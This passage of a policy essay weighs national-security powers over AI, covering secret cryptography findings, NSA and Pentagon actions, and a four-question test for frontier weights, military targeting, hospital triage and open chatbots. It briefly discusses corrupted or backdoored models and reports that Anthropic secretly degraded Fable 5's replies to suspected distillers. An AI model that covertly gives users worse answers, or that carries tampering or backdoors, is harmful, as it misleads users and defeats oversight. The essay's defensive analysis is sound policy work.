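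| Restriction on foreign access | From advice to an order covering finished models | Lifted after 18 days |
| Anthropic's designation | From hidden sabotage to a supplier's open refusal | One ruling for each side, with a rehearing request pending |

### What needs to stay secret

The cryptography case is the best argument for secrecy. If the laboratories had published their progress immediately, attackers could have started work while most of the internet still relied on the old encryption. People who find a software flaw often give the developer time to fix it before they publish. Replacing encryption takes much longer than fixing one program, so a longer delay is reasonable.

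The silence ended on 2 December, when the NSA and American technology companies announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses their researchers had found posed no immediate threat and didn't affect new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei calls this cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

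But the government could publish its rules for pauses, including who may request one, how long it may last and who hears an appeal, without revealing the mathematics of a flaw. It could also say how many models it has asked developers to hold back. VandeHei found it unclear why officials conceal the extent of their screening, and the danger of revealing a flaw doesn't explain it.

Secrecy may also be spreading to civilian work. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests of frontier models. If the reports are right, a hospital choosing a model has lost a source of independent information, even about faults unrelated to espionage.

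### Rights, research and allies

An agency can use a perfectly secure model to violate people's rights, for example by searching millions of phone records without good legal grounds. That is why the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is concerned with how security agencies use AI. The Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced came with a framework that banned some uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risks. EPIC complains that NSPM-11 has nothing comparable and that it refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the same protections cover noncitizens who count as US persons.

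Kosiba has said that the NSA will always need a person to "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complies with the law. That check is useful, but the people doing it would work for the NSA. A court or an outside inspector would be more likely to notice if the agency had misread the law.

Researchers have reason to worry about clearances. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and under the NSA's reported proposals the companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict some research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs and eventually failed. A finished model is easier to guard than a proof, because its owner can keep the weights on a few machines, whereas any capable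 mathematician may rediscover the proof.

Allies may become less willing to depend on American models. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the June restriction showed the danger of relying on them. Britain's signals intelligence officials have said they have access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, so a future order might cut off an agency that helps to defend the United States. According to Ferren, the United States also has a more direct interest because its military bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, which Japanese companies have to defend.

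Companies can damage trust too. On 11 June Anthropic apologised for silently limiting Fable 5's replies to people it suspected of trying to copy the model. It was reasonable to try to prevent this copying, known as distillation, but customers who received worse answers had no way of knowing why. Ferren wants companies and the government to decide on restrictions together, "transparently and consistently".

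### Four questions before a special power

People who disagree about the framing still share several concerns. Supporters of government-led defence point to grave national losses and to attackers that no company can stop. Supporters of industry-led security prefer ordinary rules where these work, and critics of the framing object to secret, open-ended powers. Together these concerns suggest four questions:

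1. Would a successful attack do grave harm to the nation, beyond the harm to the system's owner?
2. Is the likely attacker beyond the means of a well-run company?
3. Would an ordinary rule, such as a safety standard or a contract condition, fail to deal with the problem?
4. Does the proposed power come with independent review and an end date?

Officials should use special powers only if the answer to all four questions is yes. Otherwise, they can still give advice, share warnings and enforce ordinary law. Advice hardly needs to meet this test, because a company can ignore it.

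Parts of this are already law. Under the 2018 Act, an agency head can exclude a supplier only after finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier gets notice, which the agency can delay in an emergency, and a chance to respond. The supplier can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision. Congress evidently thought a security power could work under these conditions.

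Judicial review is useful only if judges are willing to examine the government's reasons. At the May hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth's judgement of the risk, according to Bloomberg Government. Judges who defer to the government on whether a danger exists can still ask whether its response fits that danger.

The reported request to pause cryptography research would probably pass on the first two questions, because broken encryption could harm the whole country and a foreign state might steal the research. The third question is harder to answer, because a rule about who can see the results might have protected the results without stopping the work. The request fails on the fourth, since nobody has published an end date or a way to appeal. The June restriction ended after 18 days, but Anthropic's customers couldn't have known how long it would last.

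| System | Grave national loss | Attacker beyond a company's means | Does an ordinary rule suffice? | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model weights | For a few models | Yes, if a leading state | Only partly | Secret warnings, and vetting for people who can copy the weights |
| Military targeting model | Yes | Yes | No | Secret tests by independent, cleared evaluators |
| Hospital triage model | Only if many hospitals share it | Sometimes | Usually | Safety rules, fallbacks and warnings |
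| Freely downloadable chatbot | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Public advice and a way to check for tampering |

#### Frontier model weights

The theft of weights qualifies for special powers only when the model is unusually valuable or dangerous, such as an unreleased model that a developer uses to speed up its own research. A binding standard can require several employees to approve access together, but the company needs an intelligence agency to tell it which employee a foreign service is trying to recruit.

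The government could vet only the people who are able to copy the weights. If that were, hypothetically, 40 of 4,000 employees, the other 99%, including most of the noncitizens whom Brundage worries about, could keep their jobs without a clearance. Anyone who failed the vetting should be able to appeal.

The special measures could also lapse once a freely downloadable model is as capable as the protected one, unless officials showed why they should continue. By then, a thief would gain very little from stealing the older weights. None of this supports letting the NSA decide when a company may release a model. That decision concerns what the model can do and would need its own justification.

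#### A military targeting model

The national security framing fits a military targeting model best. An enemy army wants to fool the model, and a mistake can kill the wrong people. Testers also need secret knowledge of how the enemy hides its vehicles, so an ordinary product-safety inspector couldn't do the job.

Giving the government strong powers to protect a model doesn't settle which companies may supply it. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a model that comes with unacceptable conditions, as any customer can. Designating a supplier a security risk should require more than unacceptable conditions, such as evidence that the supplier might secretly alter the model or that its restrictions would endanger troops who already rely on it. Under this standard, the Pentagon could still demand a reliable model, and other companies would have less reason to fear punishment for negotiating.

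#### A hospital triage model

A triage model helps hospital staff decide which patients to see first. Suppose someone corrupts one so that it wrongly marks one patient in 1,000 as able to wait. At a single hospital with 200 emergency patients a day, that is one dangerous mistake every five days. If 500 such hospitals use the same model, there are 100 a day. The national loss therefore depends more on how many hospitals share the model than on what the model does.

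Ordinary rules would probably provide most of the protection, even for the shared model. A health regulator can require hospitals to have nurses check a sample of the decisions, keep the previous version of the model and report odd behaviour. The NSA should warn the supplier if it learns of a planned attack, but classifying the fault would leave other hospitals using the corrupted model.

#### A freely downloadable chatbot

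The weights of a freely downloadable chatbot are already public, so there is no confidentiality to protect. Someone might still offer a tampered copy, which the developer can guard against by publishing a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint doesn't show that the original is free of backdoors. If a hospital builds a triage system on the chatbot, officials should apply the four questions to the hospital's system.

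Free models also have security benefits. Agencies can run them on classified networks without an internet connection, and Ondrejka would fund American ones because the best now come from China. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also wants the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The same day, the White House told developers it was leaving open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme.

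That makes sense for an ordinary chatbot. It is harder to defend for a model that might be able to carry out serious attacks, because the developer can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them. Officials who want to examine such a model have to do so before release, while the weights can still be kept private.
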